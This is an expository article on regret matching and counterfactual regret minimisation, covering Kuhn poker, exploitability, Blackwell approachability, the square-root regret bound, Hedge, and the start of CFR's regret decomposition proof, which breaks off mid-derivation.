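# Regret matching and counterfactual regret minimisation in large games such as Texas Hold'em

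## Hidden information, equilibrium and regret

Regret matching is a rule for a player who faces the same decision many times. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the player actually earned, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to the positive totals. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies this rule at every decision point of a game with hidden information while a program plays against itself. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced CFR as a way to compute strategies for poker. By 2017, programs that used CFR had essentially solved one two-player form of Texas Hold'em and beaten professionals at another.

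In chess, both players see the whole position, so a chess program can judge a position by looking only at what may follow. In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden, so a player who holds a middling card and faces a bet has to consider how often the opponent would bet with a strong card and how often with a weak one. That depends on how the opponent plays cards they were not dealt this time, and the opponent's best way to play them depends in turn on how the player responds to bets.

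### Kuhn poker and the game tree

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Harold Kuhn reduced poker to a game that can be solved by hand. The deck has three cards, nowadays a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot (the ante) and draws a card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 either passes or bets one chip. After a bet, Player 2 either calls by adding a chip or folds and gives up the ante. After a pass, Player 2 can also pass, which ends the hand, or bet, and then Player 1 must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot. The winner gains two chips if a bet was called and one chip otherwise. With six deals and five betting sequences, there are thirty possible hands.

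This game, drawn as a tree, is an *extensive-form game*. Each position is a *history*, the sequence of everything that has happened so far. At each history before the end of the game, either a player moves or chance does, with fixed probabilities (here, chance makes the deal). Each leaf gives a payoff for each player, and the game is *zero-sum* if the two payoffs always add up to zero.

Hidden information is represented by *information sets*, each containing all the histories that the player to act cannot tell apart. The player must act the same way at all of them. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, one for each of the three cards in each of four situations: Player 1 opening, Player 1 facing a bet after passing, Player 2 after a pass, and Player 2 after a bet. When Player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet after passing, the information set contains two histories, since Player 2 may hold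 the jack or the king.

CFR's guarantees assume *perfect recall*, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* (2014) defines this precisely as requiring that all histories in an information set share the same sequence of the acting player's earlier information sets and actions.

A *strategy* assigns a probability to each action at each of a player's information sets. Given both players' strategies, every history has a *reach probability*, the product of all the probabilities along the path to it. For either player, this product splits into that player's own part and everyone else's part, which includes the deal. Suppose Player 2 always bets a king after a pass but bets a jack only one time in three, and Player 1 always passes the queen. When Player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet, Player 1's own part is 1. The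 other part is 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18 for the history with the jack and 1/6 for the history with the king, so Player 2 has the king three times out of four.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives Player 1 the same expected payoff, called the *value* of the game. A player using an equilibrium strategy gets at least their equilibrium payoff, on average, against any opponent. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players.

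Kuhn found that Player 2 has exactly one equilibrium strategy. With the king, Player 2 always bets or calls. With the queen, Player 2 passes after a pass and calls a bet one time in three. With the jack, Player 2 folds to a bet and bluffs one time in three after a pass. Player 1 has infinitely many equilibrium strategies, one for each probability g of opening with a bet when holding the king. For a given g, Player 1 opens with a bet on the jack with probability g/3 and calls with the queen with probability g/3 + 1/3. If g = 0, Player 1 always passes first, and the six equally likely deals come out as follows.

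| Player 1 | Player 2 | Play | Player 1's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| jack | queen | both pass | −1 |
| jack | king | Player 2 bets, Player 1 folds | −1 |
| queen | jack | Player 2 bluffs 1/3 of the time, Player 1 calls 1/3 of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| queen | king | Player 2 bets, Player 1 calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| king | jack | Player 2 bluffs 1/3 of the time, Player 1 calls | +4/3 |
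| king | queen | both pass | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn tentatively attributed the disadvantage to Player 1 having to act first.

Player 2 bluffs at a frequency that Player 1 cannot exploit. Three in four of Player 2's bets are made with a king, so calling with a queen earns 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1 on average, the same as folding. If Player 2 stops bluffing and changes nothing else, Player 1 can raise their average from −1/18 to +1/18 by folding every queen to a bet and opening with a bet on every king.

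That loss of 1/9 of a chip is the *exploitability* of the no-bluff strategy. The general definition uses a *best response*, the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent. Write u(x, y) for Player 1's expected payoff when Player 1 plays x and Player 2 plays y, and v for the value of the game. Player 1's strategy x then has exploitability v − min u(x, ·), and Player 2's strategy y has exploitability max u(·, y) − v. For a program that plays both seats, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, average the two:

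exploitability of (x, y) = ½ [ max u(·, y) − min u(x, ·) ]

Averaging over both seats cancels the game's value v, which nobody knew for any full-sized poker game at the time. All the hold'em exploitability figures that follow use this average. Some papers report the sum instead, which is twice as large.

The unit in hold'em is the mbb/g, a thousandth of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of two forced bets. Zinkevich and colleagues point out that a player who folds every hand of the limit game loses 750 mbb/g, and that a player who is better than another by 10 mbb/g needs over a million hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead. Short matches are therefore weak evidence of strength. Exploitability involves no luck, but calculating it takes a lot of computation. An ordinary best-response calculation visits every position once, which for two-player limit hold'em would take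 ten years at three billion positions a second. Johanson and colleagues reorganised the calculation and avoided most of that work.

### Texas Hold'em

In Texas Hold'em, each player gets two private cards from a standard deck, and up to five public cards are dealt face up. There are four betting rounds: the pre-flop, before any public cards are dealt; the flop, after three; the turn, after a fourth; and the river, after a fifth. In each round, players take turns to fold, check or call (stay in without raising the stakes), or bet or raise. If two or more players remain after the river betting, the best five-card hand made from private and public cards wins the pot.

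*Heads-up* means two players, who alternate seats from hand to hand. In *limit* hold'em the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises. In *no-limit* hold'em a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Heads-up limit hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, and it has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. Schmid's *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives about 6 × 10¹⁶¹ for the no-limit game of the Annual Computer Poker Competition.

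### Linear programming and its limits

Game theorists could solve two-player zero-sum games long before CFR. The textbook method first lists each player's *complete* strategies, which name one definite action at every information set. Player 1's strategies form the rows of a table, Player 2's form the columns, and each cell holds the expected payoff. Finding the best mixture of rows is then a linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints.

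Kuhn poker gives a table of 27 rows and 64 columns, which Kuhn reduced to 8 by 4 by discarding plans that could not help. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. According to Bowling, Burch and colleagues in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Leduc hold'em, a small research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has 288 information sets and more than 10⁸⁶ complete plans. That is too many for any computer to store the table.

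The way around this is the *sequence form*, which Romanovskii discovered and Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel later developed. It represents a strategy by the player's own reach probabilities, one number for each sequence of actions the player can take. Player 1's vector x must satisfy two kinds of condition. The empty sequence gets 1, and at each information set the numbers for the available actions add up to the number for the sequence that leads there. With the jack, for instance, x(pass) + x(bet) = 1 and x(pass, call) + x(pass, fold) = x(pass). Write these conditions as Ex = e, and Player 2's as Fy = f. Put into a matrix A, for each pair of sequences, the payoff at the leaf where they meet times the probability of the deal (summed, if they meet at several leaves). Then

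u(x, y) = xᵀAy

For Kuhn poker A is 13 by 13, with thirty non-zero entries, one per possible hand.

Now fix y. Player 1's best response maximises xᵀ(Ay) subject to Ex = e and x ≥ 0. Every linear maximisation has a dual, a minimisation with the same optimal value, and here it is to minimise eᵀp subject to Eᵀp ≥ Ay. Letting y vary as well gives a single linear programme:

minimise eᵀp over p and y, subject to Eᵀp ≥ Ay, Fy = f, y ≥ 0

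The programme's solution is the strategy y that minimises the payoff of Player 1's best response, so y is an equilibrium strategy for Player 2. The programme grows in proportion to the game tree and can be solved in polynomial time.

This was a huge advance for poker, but far from enough to solve full-sized games. In 2005 Gilpin and Sandholm used it to solve Rhode Island hold'em, an invented game with 3.94 million information sets after merging hands that differ only by a relabelling of suits. Limit hold'em has about three and a half million times as many after the same kind of merging. Bowling and colleagues note that efficient linear-programming methods need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets, whereas CFR's grows in proportion to the number. In the late 1990s Koller and Pfeffer had written of solving full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever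 be able to do so". *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (2020) revives linear programming with an algorithm whose memory grows only with the number of non-zero entries in the constraints, but programs reached full-sized hold'em through regret minimisation.

### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose two players play the same game for T rounds, or *iterations*, using strategies x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T. A player's *cumulative regret* is how much more the best single fixed strategy would have earned over all the rounds, against exactly what the opponent played, than the player earned:

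R₁ = max over x of Σₜ [ u(x, yₜ) − u(xₜ, yₜ) ]

R₂ = max over y of Σₜ [ u(xₜ, yₜ) − u(xₜ, y) ]

*Average regret* is R₁/T or R₂/T. A learning rule minimises regret if its average regret falls to zero (or below) as T grows, whatever the opponent does. Regret matching minimises regret in this sense.

The *average strategies* x̄ and ȳ are averages of the players' own reach probabilities, the vectors of the sequence form. At a single information set, this amounts to averaging the action probabilities with each iteration weighted by the player's own probability of getting there. Suppose that in one iteration Player 1 always passes with the queen and then calls a bet, and in the next always bets with the queen but would fold to a bet after passing. The average strategy passes half the time and always calls a bet after passing, because the second iteration has zero weight at that decision. A plain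 average of the action probabilities would call only half the time.

With the weights right, payoffs average correctly too. Since u(x, y) = xᵀAy is linear in y, the mean of u(x, yₜ) over the iterations equals u(x, ȳ), and the same goes for x̄. Dividing the regrets by T therefore gives

R₁/T = max u(·, ȳ) − (1/T) Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ)

R₂/T = (1/T) Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min u(x̄, ·)

Add the two lines and the sums cancel:

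max u(·, ȳ) − min u(x̄, ·) = (R₁ + R₂)/T

If both average regrets are at most ε, the right-hand side is at most 2ε. The payoff u(x̄, ȳ) lies between the minimum and the maximum on the left, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating, and the average strategies form a *2ε-equilibrium*. Under the two-seat convention, the left-hand side is twice the exploitability of (x̄, ȳ), so exploitability is at most ε.

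Two learners that each only keep their own regret low therefore find an equilibrium together, even though neither knows anything about equilibrium. The proof uses the zero-sum condition to cancel one player's earnings against the other's losses. It also requires both regrets to be computed from the same pairs (xₜ, yₜ). Many fast versions of CFR don't meet this requirement because they update the players in turn, so the second player responds to the first player's new strategy. Schmid warns that updating in turn can fail to converge with an arbitrary regret-minimising rule, but other proofs restore the guarantee for some rules, including regret matching.

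The theorem does not cover the latest strategies x_T and y_T, which may cycle forever. Schmid gives a game with two actions each, in which Player 1 receives 1 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B, and −2 if they differ. In equilibrium both play A two-thirds of the time, and the value is 0. If the players take turns playing the best response to the other's last move, Player 1 alternates A, B, A, B while Player 2 alternates B, A, B, A, and Player 1 loses 2 every round. Their average strategies settle at half A and half B, which is not the equilibrium either.

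Averaging fails here because it helps only when the learners' average regret is falling. Always playing B would have earned Player 1 an average of 1, so Player 1's average regret stays at 3 however long the game lasts, and Player 2's stays at −1.5. The sum, 1.5, is exactly the combined amount by which best responses beat the two half-and-half strategies.

In practice the current strategy sometimes does well anyway. Bowling and colleagues found that in CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, the exploitability of the current strategies regularly approached zero, which does not happen in ordinary CFR. Based on this observation rather than a theorem, they skipped the averaging and used the current strategies as their solution to limit hold'em.

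## Regret matching and the proof of its square-root bound

Reaching equilibrium through low regret requires a rule that keeps regret low against any opponent. Regret matching does this and has no parameters to tune.

Take a single decision with a finite set A of actions, |A| of them, and repeat it for T rounds. In round t the player chooses a strategy σₜ, and the opponent's move fixes a payoff uₜ(a) for each action a. Afterwards the player learns the payoffs of all the actions, including those not taken. Write σₜ · uₜ for the player's expected payoff, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by the strategy's probabilities. The regret for action a in that round is

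rₜ(a) = uₜ(a) − σₜ · uₜ

and the cumulative regret Rₜ(a) is the sum of these numbers up to round t. No mixture of actions can earn more in hindsight than the best single action, so the largest of the |A| totals is the player's cumulative regret in the sense that the equilibrium theorem requires.

Let Rₜ⁺(a) be Rₜ(a) if that is positive and zero otherwise, and let Sₜ be the sum of Rₜ⁺(a) over all the actions. Regret matching then plays

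σₜ₊₁(a) = Rₜ⁺(a) / Sₜ

If Sₜ is zero, the player has done at least as well as every fixed action and may play anything. Programs usually choose each action with equal probability in this case.

The name and the rule come from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000). The paper's main procedure instead tracks a regret for every pair of actions and leads any number of players to a looser kind of equilibrium. The rule above, which uses "unconditional" regrets, appears only in the discussion near the end. Hart and Mas-Colell state there that it leaves no regret in the long run, whatever the other players do, and omit the proof because it resembles an earlier one. The paper won a Test of Time Award in 2020 from SIGecom, the computer scientists' society for economics and computation.

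The guarantee dates from 1957, when James Hannan proved that it is achieved by a procedure that plays a smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's past moves. His result drew little attention. According to *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), computer scientists rediscovered the work in the 1990s, and game theorists now call the property *Hannan consistency*.

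### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the actions are listed in the order rock, paper, scissors. The player has no regrets yet and starts by choosing each action with equal probability.

In round 1 the opponent plays rock. Rock would have earned 0, paper 1 and scissors −1, and the uniform strategy earns 0 on average, so the regrets are (0, 1, −1). Only paper has a positive total, so the player plays only paper in round 2. The opponent then plays scissors. Rock would have earned 1, paper −1 and scissors 0, and the player earned −1, so the regrets are (2, 0, 1). The totals become (2, 1, 0), and the next strategy is rock two-thirds of the time and paper one-third.

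Suppose the opponent next plays paper, the best response to a strategy that favours rock. Rock, paper and scissors then have payoffs of −1, 0 and 1, and the player earns −2/3 on average. After this round, the cumulative regrets for the three actions are equal.

| Round | Strategy | Opponent | Regrets this round | Cumulative regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | rock | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
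| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | scissors | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | paper | (−1/3, 2/3, 5/3) | (5/3, 5/3, 5/3) |

The last line is easy to check. The opponent has played each action once, so any fixed action would have earned 0 over the three rounds. The player earned 0 − 1 − 2/3 = −5/3, so every action has a regret of 5/3 and the player goes back to equal probabilities.

Scissors earned the player nothing in the first two rounds and got no weight in round 3, although it would have won that round. Regret matching does not predict the opponent's next move. It keeps the total regrets from growing too fast, and it does so for a geometric reason.

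### Blackwell's approachability theorem

Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied repeated games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number. A set of these lists is *approachable* if the player can force the average payoff as close to the set as desired, whatever the opponent does.

Blackwell's theorem covers closed convex regions, which have no dents or holes. When the current average payoff lies outside the region, a flat boundary separates the region from the average. This boundary passes through the point of the region nearest the average, at right angles to the line joining that point to the average. If the player has a mixed action whose expected payoff falls on the region's side of the boundary, or on the boundary itself, no matter what the opponent does, the player uses it. The region is approachable exactly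 when such an action exists for every boundary of this kind.

Each round moves the average payoff a small step towards the latest payoff. The latest payoff lies no further out than the region's boundary, so the step tends to bring the average closer to the region. A step may overshoot sideways, but the steps shrink as 1/t. A lecture note from Columbia University shows that, for payoffs of length at most 1, the average is within 2/√t of the region after t rounds.

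For regret, the payoff in each round is the list of regrets rₜ, and the region to approach is where no regret is positive. With two actions, this region is the lower-left quarter of the plane. If the average regrets are (0.3, 0.1), the nearest point of that quarter is the corner (0, 0), and the boundary is the line through the corner at right angles to (0.3, 0.1). Regret matching plays (3/4, 1/4). Let d be how much more the first action earns than the second in the next round. The regrets in that round are then (d/4, −3d/4), which lies on the boundary for every d. If the average regrets are instead (0.3, −0.2), the nearest point is (0, −0.2) and the boundary is the vertical axis. Regret matching then plays only the first action, so that action's regret in the next round is zero and the new payoff again lies on the boundary.

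The same holds for any number of actions. In *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1999) give a short proof that the right mixture for any boundary is the direction perpendicular to it, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. For the region of no positive regret, that direction is the list of positive regrets, so regret matching is Blackwell's procedure applied to this region.

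Conversely, Abernethy and colleagues showed in 2011 that any rule that minimises regret in a suitable online problem yields a procedure for approaching a Blackwell set. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) describes regret minimisation and approachability as equivalent in this sense.

### The proof

Let Δ be the difference between the largest and smallest possible payoffs in a round. In rock-paper-scissors, Δ = 2. The claim is that after T rounds of regret matching, no action has a cumulative regret above Δ√(|A|T).

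Begin with the next round's regrets, and multiply each by the positive part of that action's current total. Adding up over the actions gives

Rₜ⁺ · rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ⁺ · uₜ₊₁ − Sₜ (σₜ₊₁ · uₜ₊₁)

By the definition of the rule, Rₜ⁺ is Sₜ times σₜ₊₁. The two terms on the right are equal, and so

Rₜ⁺ · rₜ₊₁ = 0

When Sₜ = 0 this holds trivially, so the player may use any strategy. The next regret vector is at right angles to the vector of positive totals. In round 3 of the example, the positive totals were (2, 1, 0) and the regrets were (−1/3, 2/3, 5/3), so their dot product was −2/3 + 2/3 + 0 = 0. It would also have been zero if the opponent had played rock, giving regrets of (−1/3, 2/3, −4/3), or scissors, giving (2/3, −4/3, −1/3).

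The proof then follows the squared length of the positive totals, ‖Rₜ⁺‖², which is the sum of their squares. For any two numbers x and y,

[(x + y)⁺]² ≤ (x⁺ + y)²

If x + y is negative or zero, the left side is 0. Otherwise x + y is positive and no larger than x⁺ + y, so its square is no larger either. Apply this to each action, with x = Rₜ(a) and y = rₜ₊₁(a), and add up:

‖Rₜ₊₁⁺‖² ≤ ‖Rₜ⁺‖² + 2 Rₜ⁺ · rₜ₊₁ + ‖rₜ₊₁‖²

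The middle term is zero. Each regret in a round is the difference between a payoff and an average of payoffs, so its size is at most Δ, and the sum of |A| squares is at most |A|Δ². Hence

‖Rₜ₊₁⁺‖² ≤ ‖Rₜ⁺‖² + |A|Δ²

The squared length starts at 0, so after T rounds it is at most |A|Δ²T. No single entry of a vector exceeds the vector's length, and therefore

max over a of R_T(a) ≤ ‖R_T⁺‖ ≤ Δ√(|A|T)

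Dividing by T gives an average regret of at most Δ√(|A|/T), which goes to zero as T grows. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) obtain the same bound for payoffs between 0 and 1 in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, as a special case of a theorem about a family of rules.

The example obeys the inequality with room to spare. These are the squared lengths before any use of the cruder limit |A|Δ² = 12:

| Round | ‖Rₜ⁺‖² | Most the inequality allows |
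|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 3 | 25/3 | 5 + 10/3 = 25/3 |

In rounds 1 and 2 the slack comes from scissors, whose total regret was negative or had just risen back to zero. In round 3 every total is positive and the two sides are equal. The largest regret fell in that round from 2 to 5/3, while the vector's length grew to about 2.9, so the final step is also loosest there.

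The proof does not depend on where the payoffs come from. The opponent may know the rule, work out σₜ in advance and choose the most damaging reply. The payoffs may belong to a different game every round, as long as they stay within a range of Δ. CFR needs this generality because the payoffs at one decision point change with the strategies elsewhere in the game. However, regret ignores how the opponent might have reacted if the player had stuck to one fixed action.

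Regret matching tolerates small errors. If the sum Rₜ⁺ · rₜ₊₁ equals some εₜ instead of zero, the squared length grows by an extra 2εₜ in that round. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (2014) uses this to show that regret matching with estimated regrets still drives average regret to zero, provided the sum of the errors grows more slowly than T².

In an actual game, a player must choose a single action each round, not a weighted mixture. Hart and Mas-Colell's version draws one action at random and measures regret against what that action earned. The right-angle property then holds on average over the draw, and so does the bound. A player can also compute the regrets from expected payoffs, as above, and use the random draw only to choose the action played. In that case Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's results imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the player's total payoff falls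 short of the total expected payoff by no more than Δ√((T/2) ln(1/δ)). Over 10,000 rounds, there is a 99% chance that the shortfall is less than 152Δ, which is a little below the regret bound for three actions, 173Δ.

### Rules that break the proof

The right-angle property is the delicate step in the proof, and it can fail if the player always takes the action with the highest regret. That rule amounts to *fictitious play*, which always picks the best reply to the opponent's past moves. Hart and Mas-Colell test it on a game with two actions that pays the player 1 for matching the opponent and 0 otherwise. The opponent works out which action the player will take and plays the other one. The player earns nothing, and in every round the action not taken would have earned 1. After T rounds the two regrets add up to T, so one of them is at least T/2. An opponent can exploit any deterministic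 rule in the same way, so a player who wants no regret has to randomise.

Randomising is not enough either if the player splits the probability evenly between all actions with positive regret, however large or small the regrets are. In the same matching game, the opponent plays the first action when only the second has positive regret, and the second action otherwise. When both regrets are positive, the player tosses a fair coin and the round's regrets are (−1/2, 1/2) on average. When only the second is positive, they are (1, 0). The average regret stays near (0, 1/3), where the two cases balance with the first twice as common, so it never shrinks to zero. With proportional weights, the player would put almost all the probability on the second action near that point, and so would nearly always match an opponent playing the second action.

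A third variation is to keep only the positive part of each round's regret and add those up. An algorithm from 2020, regret matching++, does this, and its inventors published a proof that it leaves no regret. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) shows that the proof cannot be right, because it would put a limit on a quantity that no rule can limit. Let the opponent pay 1 for whichever of two actions the player is less likely to choose and 0 for the other. The unlikely action has a regret of at least 1/2 in every round. Over T rounds, one of the two actions collects that regret at least T/2 times, and its sum of positive parts reaches at least T/4. In terms of the proof above, the right-angle property needs the negative regrets to cancel the positive ones, and regret matching++ discards them before they can. (Regret matching+, a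 successful variant of the rule, removes negative amounts only from the running totals.)

The other steps can also fail, for reasons unrelated to the player's rule. The proof must track the positive totals instead of the full vector, because an action can lose Δ in every round and its regret of −ΔT would outweigh everything else. Δ must also be fixed, because otherwise the opponent could double the stakes each round, and the latest round would always matter as much as all the earlier ones combined.

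### Why no rule beats √T against every opponent

If the opponent tosses a fair coin each round to decide which of two actions pays 1 and which pays 0, every rule earns T/2 on average over T rounds, because the player cannot predict the coin. The best fixed choice in hindsight is the action that paid more often, and it earns H, the number of times it paid. Random-walk theory gives an expected excess of H over T/2 of roughly √(T/(2π)), or 0.4√T, which is about 40 over 10,000 rounds.

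This regret is an average over all the sequences the coin could produce, so at least one sequence must cause at least that much regret, and an opponent could play it. This holds for every rule, however much computation it uses. Hart and Mas-Colell make the same point in a remark that if the other players draw their moves from a fixed distribution, chance alone leaves errors of order 1/√t in the averages.

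For two actions and Δ = 1, regret matching guarantees a cumulative regret of at most √2 × √T, or about 141 after 10,000 rounds. No rule can guarantee less than about 40. The √T growth is therefore optimal, and a better bound could only improve the constant or the dependence on the number of actions.

### Hedge and the number of actions

The best-known alternative to regret matching is called *Hedge*, *multiplicative weights* or *exponential weights*. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016) credits it to Littlestone and Warmuth and, independently, Vovk. The player tracks the total payoff Uₜ(a) that each action would have earned so far, instead of regrets, and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(ηUₜ(a)), so even the worst action has some chance of being chosen. The *learning rate* η is a positive number that the player must set.

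The bound has a proof of similar length, which follows the sum Wₜ of all the weights exp(ηUₜ(a)). At the start W₀ = |A|, and at the end W_T is at least exp(η max U_T), the weight of the best action. In each round, an inequality due to Hoeffding gives

ln(Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁) ≤ η σₜ · uₜ + η²Δ²/8

Adding up over the rounds, comparing the two ends and dividing by η leaves

regret ≤ (ln |A|)/η + ηΔ²T/8

A small η makes the first term large and a large η makes the second term large. They balance at η = √(8 ln |A| / T) / Δ, which gives

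regret ≤ Δ√((T/2) ln |A|)

The bound now depends on the logarithm of the number of actions. This table gives the number of rounds each rule needs to guarantee an average regret of at most Δ/100.

| Actions | Regret matching | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | about 3,500 |
| 3 | 30,000 | about 5,500 |
| 10 | 100,000 | about 11,500 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | about 34,500 |

The figures for Hedge assume that the player knows T in advance and sets η accordingly. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a learning rate that falls over time removes this requirement, but it roughly doubles the bound and so roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed. Regret matching still has the larger bound in every row.

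Coin tosses also show that the logarithm in Hedge's bound is the best possible. If a separate fair coin decides whether each action pays 0 or 1 in each round, then with many actions the luckiest one beats the average by about √((T/2) ln |A|) over T rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that this matches Hedge's bound, including the constant, in the limit of many rounds and many actions.

The √|A| in regret matching's bound comes from measuring the vector of regrets by its Euclidean length, to which every action contributes. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's family of rules raises each positive regret to a power p − 1 and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the results. Regret matching is the case p = 2. A larger p puts more weight on the actions with the largest regrets. With p = 2 ln |A| and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound becomes √(eT(2 ln |A| − 1)). For a thousand actions this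 is about 5.9√T, compared with 31.6√T for regret matching and 1.9√T for Hedge.

In limit hold'em the difference between regret matching's bound and Hedge's is small, because a player never has more than three actions to choose from. If a learner instead treated every complete plan for a game as a single action, regret matching's bound for Leduc hold'em would contain a factor of 10⁴³ and Hedge's a factor of only about ten, though neither rule could be run on so many plans.

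### A worst-case bound is not a forecast

The √T bound has to hold for the worst possible sequence of payoffs, and most opponents produce payoffs far from that worst case. Against an opponent who always plays rock, regret matching plays uniformly in the first round and paper in every later round. Its largest cumulative regret is 1 after the first round and stays at 1, while the bound after 10,000 rounds is 346.

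The opponent who makes √T regret unavoidable tosses coins rather than learning, whereas in self-play the payoffs come from another copy of the program, whose strategy reacts to what has happened. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds* (2023) calls the worst-case framework "overly pessimistic" for self-play, where regret can be far smaller. For two players with equally many actions in a game given by a single payoff table, *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves a lower bound that matches, up to a constant, the rate of an algorithm called optimistic Hedge, whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/T. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that a modified form of regret matching converges faster than this near a unique equilibrium.

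The table of rounds above therefore does not rank the two rules for solving games. Hedge has the better guarantee against an adversary, but that does not determine which rule reaches an equilibrium sooner against a copy of itself. Measured speed can also differ greatly from the proved rate. For example, regret matching+ has the same proved 1/√T rate as regret matching, yet *Conic Blackwell Algorithm* (2021) describes its performance on zero-sum games as "extremely strong".

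## Counterfactual regret: one learner at every information set

Regret matching keeps a running total for each action, but a large game has far too many complete plans to treat each one as an action. CFR instead runs a separate copy of regret matching at each information set, where there are only a few actions to choose from. Zinkevich and colleagues found payoffs for these copies that guarantee low regret in the whole game if regret is low at every information set.

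### Counterfactual value and regret

Take one player, i. Write πᵢ(h) for the player's own part of the reach probability of a history h, and π₋ᵢ(h) for everyone else's part, which includes the deal. Let u(h, a) be the player's expected payoff if the hand has got as far as h, the player takes action a, and both players then follow their current strategies. The *counterfactual value* of action a at information set I is

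v(I, a) = Σ over h in I of π₋ᵢ(h) u(h, a)

The value of the information set itself is the average over the actions, weighted by the current strategy σ:

v(I) = Σ over a of σ(I, a) v(I, a)

The *counterfactual regret* for action a in iteration t is the difference,

rₜ(I, a) = vₜ(I, a) − vₜ(I)

and R_T(I, a) is its total over T iterations. CFR applies regret matching to these totals.

The sum of the weights π₋ᵢ(h) over the histories in I, written π₋ᵢ(I), is the probability that the hand would reach I if the player did everything possible to get there. The word "counterfactual" refers to this hypothetical. Zinkevich and colleagues define the value as an average over the histories in I, which involves dividing by π₋ᵢ(I), and then multiply the regret by π₋ᵢ(I). *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (2023) points out that the two steps cancel, so a program can skip both.

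In the earlier Kuhn poker example, Player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet after passing. Chance and Player 2 together contribute a probability of 1/18 to the history where Player 2 holds the jack and 1/6 to the one where Player 2 holds the king. The counterfactual value of calling is 1/18 × 2 − 1/6 × 2 = −2/9, and that of folding is −(1/18 + 1/6) = −2/9. The values are equal because Player 2 is bluffing at the equilibrium rate, so neither action has any regret.

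### Why the player's own reach probability is left out

Regret compares the player's results with those of the best fixed strategy, which may reach decisions that the current strategy avoids. Suppose Player 1 currently opens with a bet on every card. Player 1 then never faces a bet after passing, so Player 1's own part of the reach probability for that decision is zero. If the weight included that part, every regret there would be zero and a bad strategy would stay bad. This would make passing look worse than it is, so Player 1 might never return to it. The counterfactual weight leaves out Player 1's part, so the strategy for that decision keeps improving even while Player 1 avoids it.

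Everyone else's part has to stay in, because it carries the information about hidden cards. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, ran CFR on Kuhn poker alongside a version of fictitious play that treated the opponent's possible cards as equally likely at every decision, whatever the opponent had done. After 2,000 iterations, the exploitability of the fictitious-play strategies was still 0.17 of a chip per hand, against 0.0045 for CFR. (Rawat adds up the two players' losses. All of Rawat's figures here are halved to match the two-seat average.)

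### Total regret is at most the sum of the local regrets

Let R⁺(I) be the largest of the totals R_T(I, a) at an information set, or zero if none is positive. The theorem at the centre of CFR is that a player's cumulative regret in the whole game satisfies

Rᵢ ≤ Σ over I of R⁺(I)

where the sum runs over all of the player's information sets. Zinkevich and colleagues left the proof out of the conference paper and gave it in a longer version. It starts at the player's last decisions and works up the tree.

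Consider an information set I and an action a there. After a, either the hand ends before the player acts again, or it arrives at one of the player's next information sets, I′. Suppose the opponent and the deal carry play from h in I to h′ in I′ with probability p. Then π₋ᵢ(h′) = π₋ᵢ(h) × p, because the player's own choice of a does not enter π₋ᵢ. The counterfactual value of I′ therefore already contains the right weights, and the values simply add up:

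vₜ(I, a) = eₜ(I, a) + Σ over I′ after (I, a) of vₜ(I′)

Here eₜ(I, a) collects the weighted payoffs of the hands that end before the player's next decision.

Now let the player switch, in every iteration, to some other way of playing x at I and at all later information sets, while the opponent plays as before. Write vₜ(I; x) for the value of I after the switch, and let F(I) be the most the player could have gained this way:

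F(I) = max over x of Σₜ [ vₜ(I; x) − vₜ(I) ]

If x takes action a at I, its value is eₜ(I, a) plus the sum of the values vₜ(I′; x). The term eₜ(I, a) is the same with or without the switch, so

vₜ(I; x) − vₜ(I) = [ vₜ(I, a) − vₜ(I) ] + Σ over I′ after (I, a) of [ vₜ(I′; x) − vₜ(I′) ]

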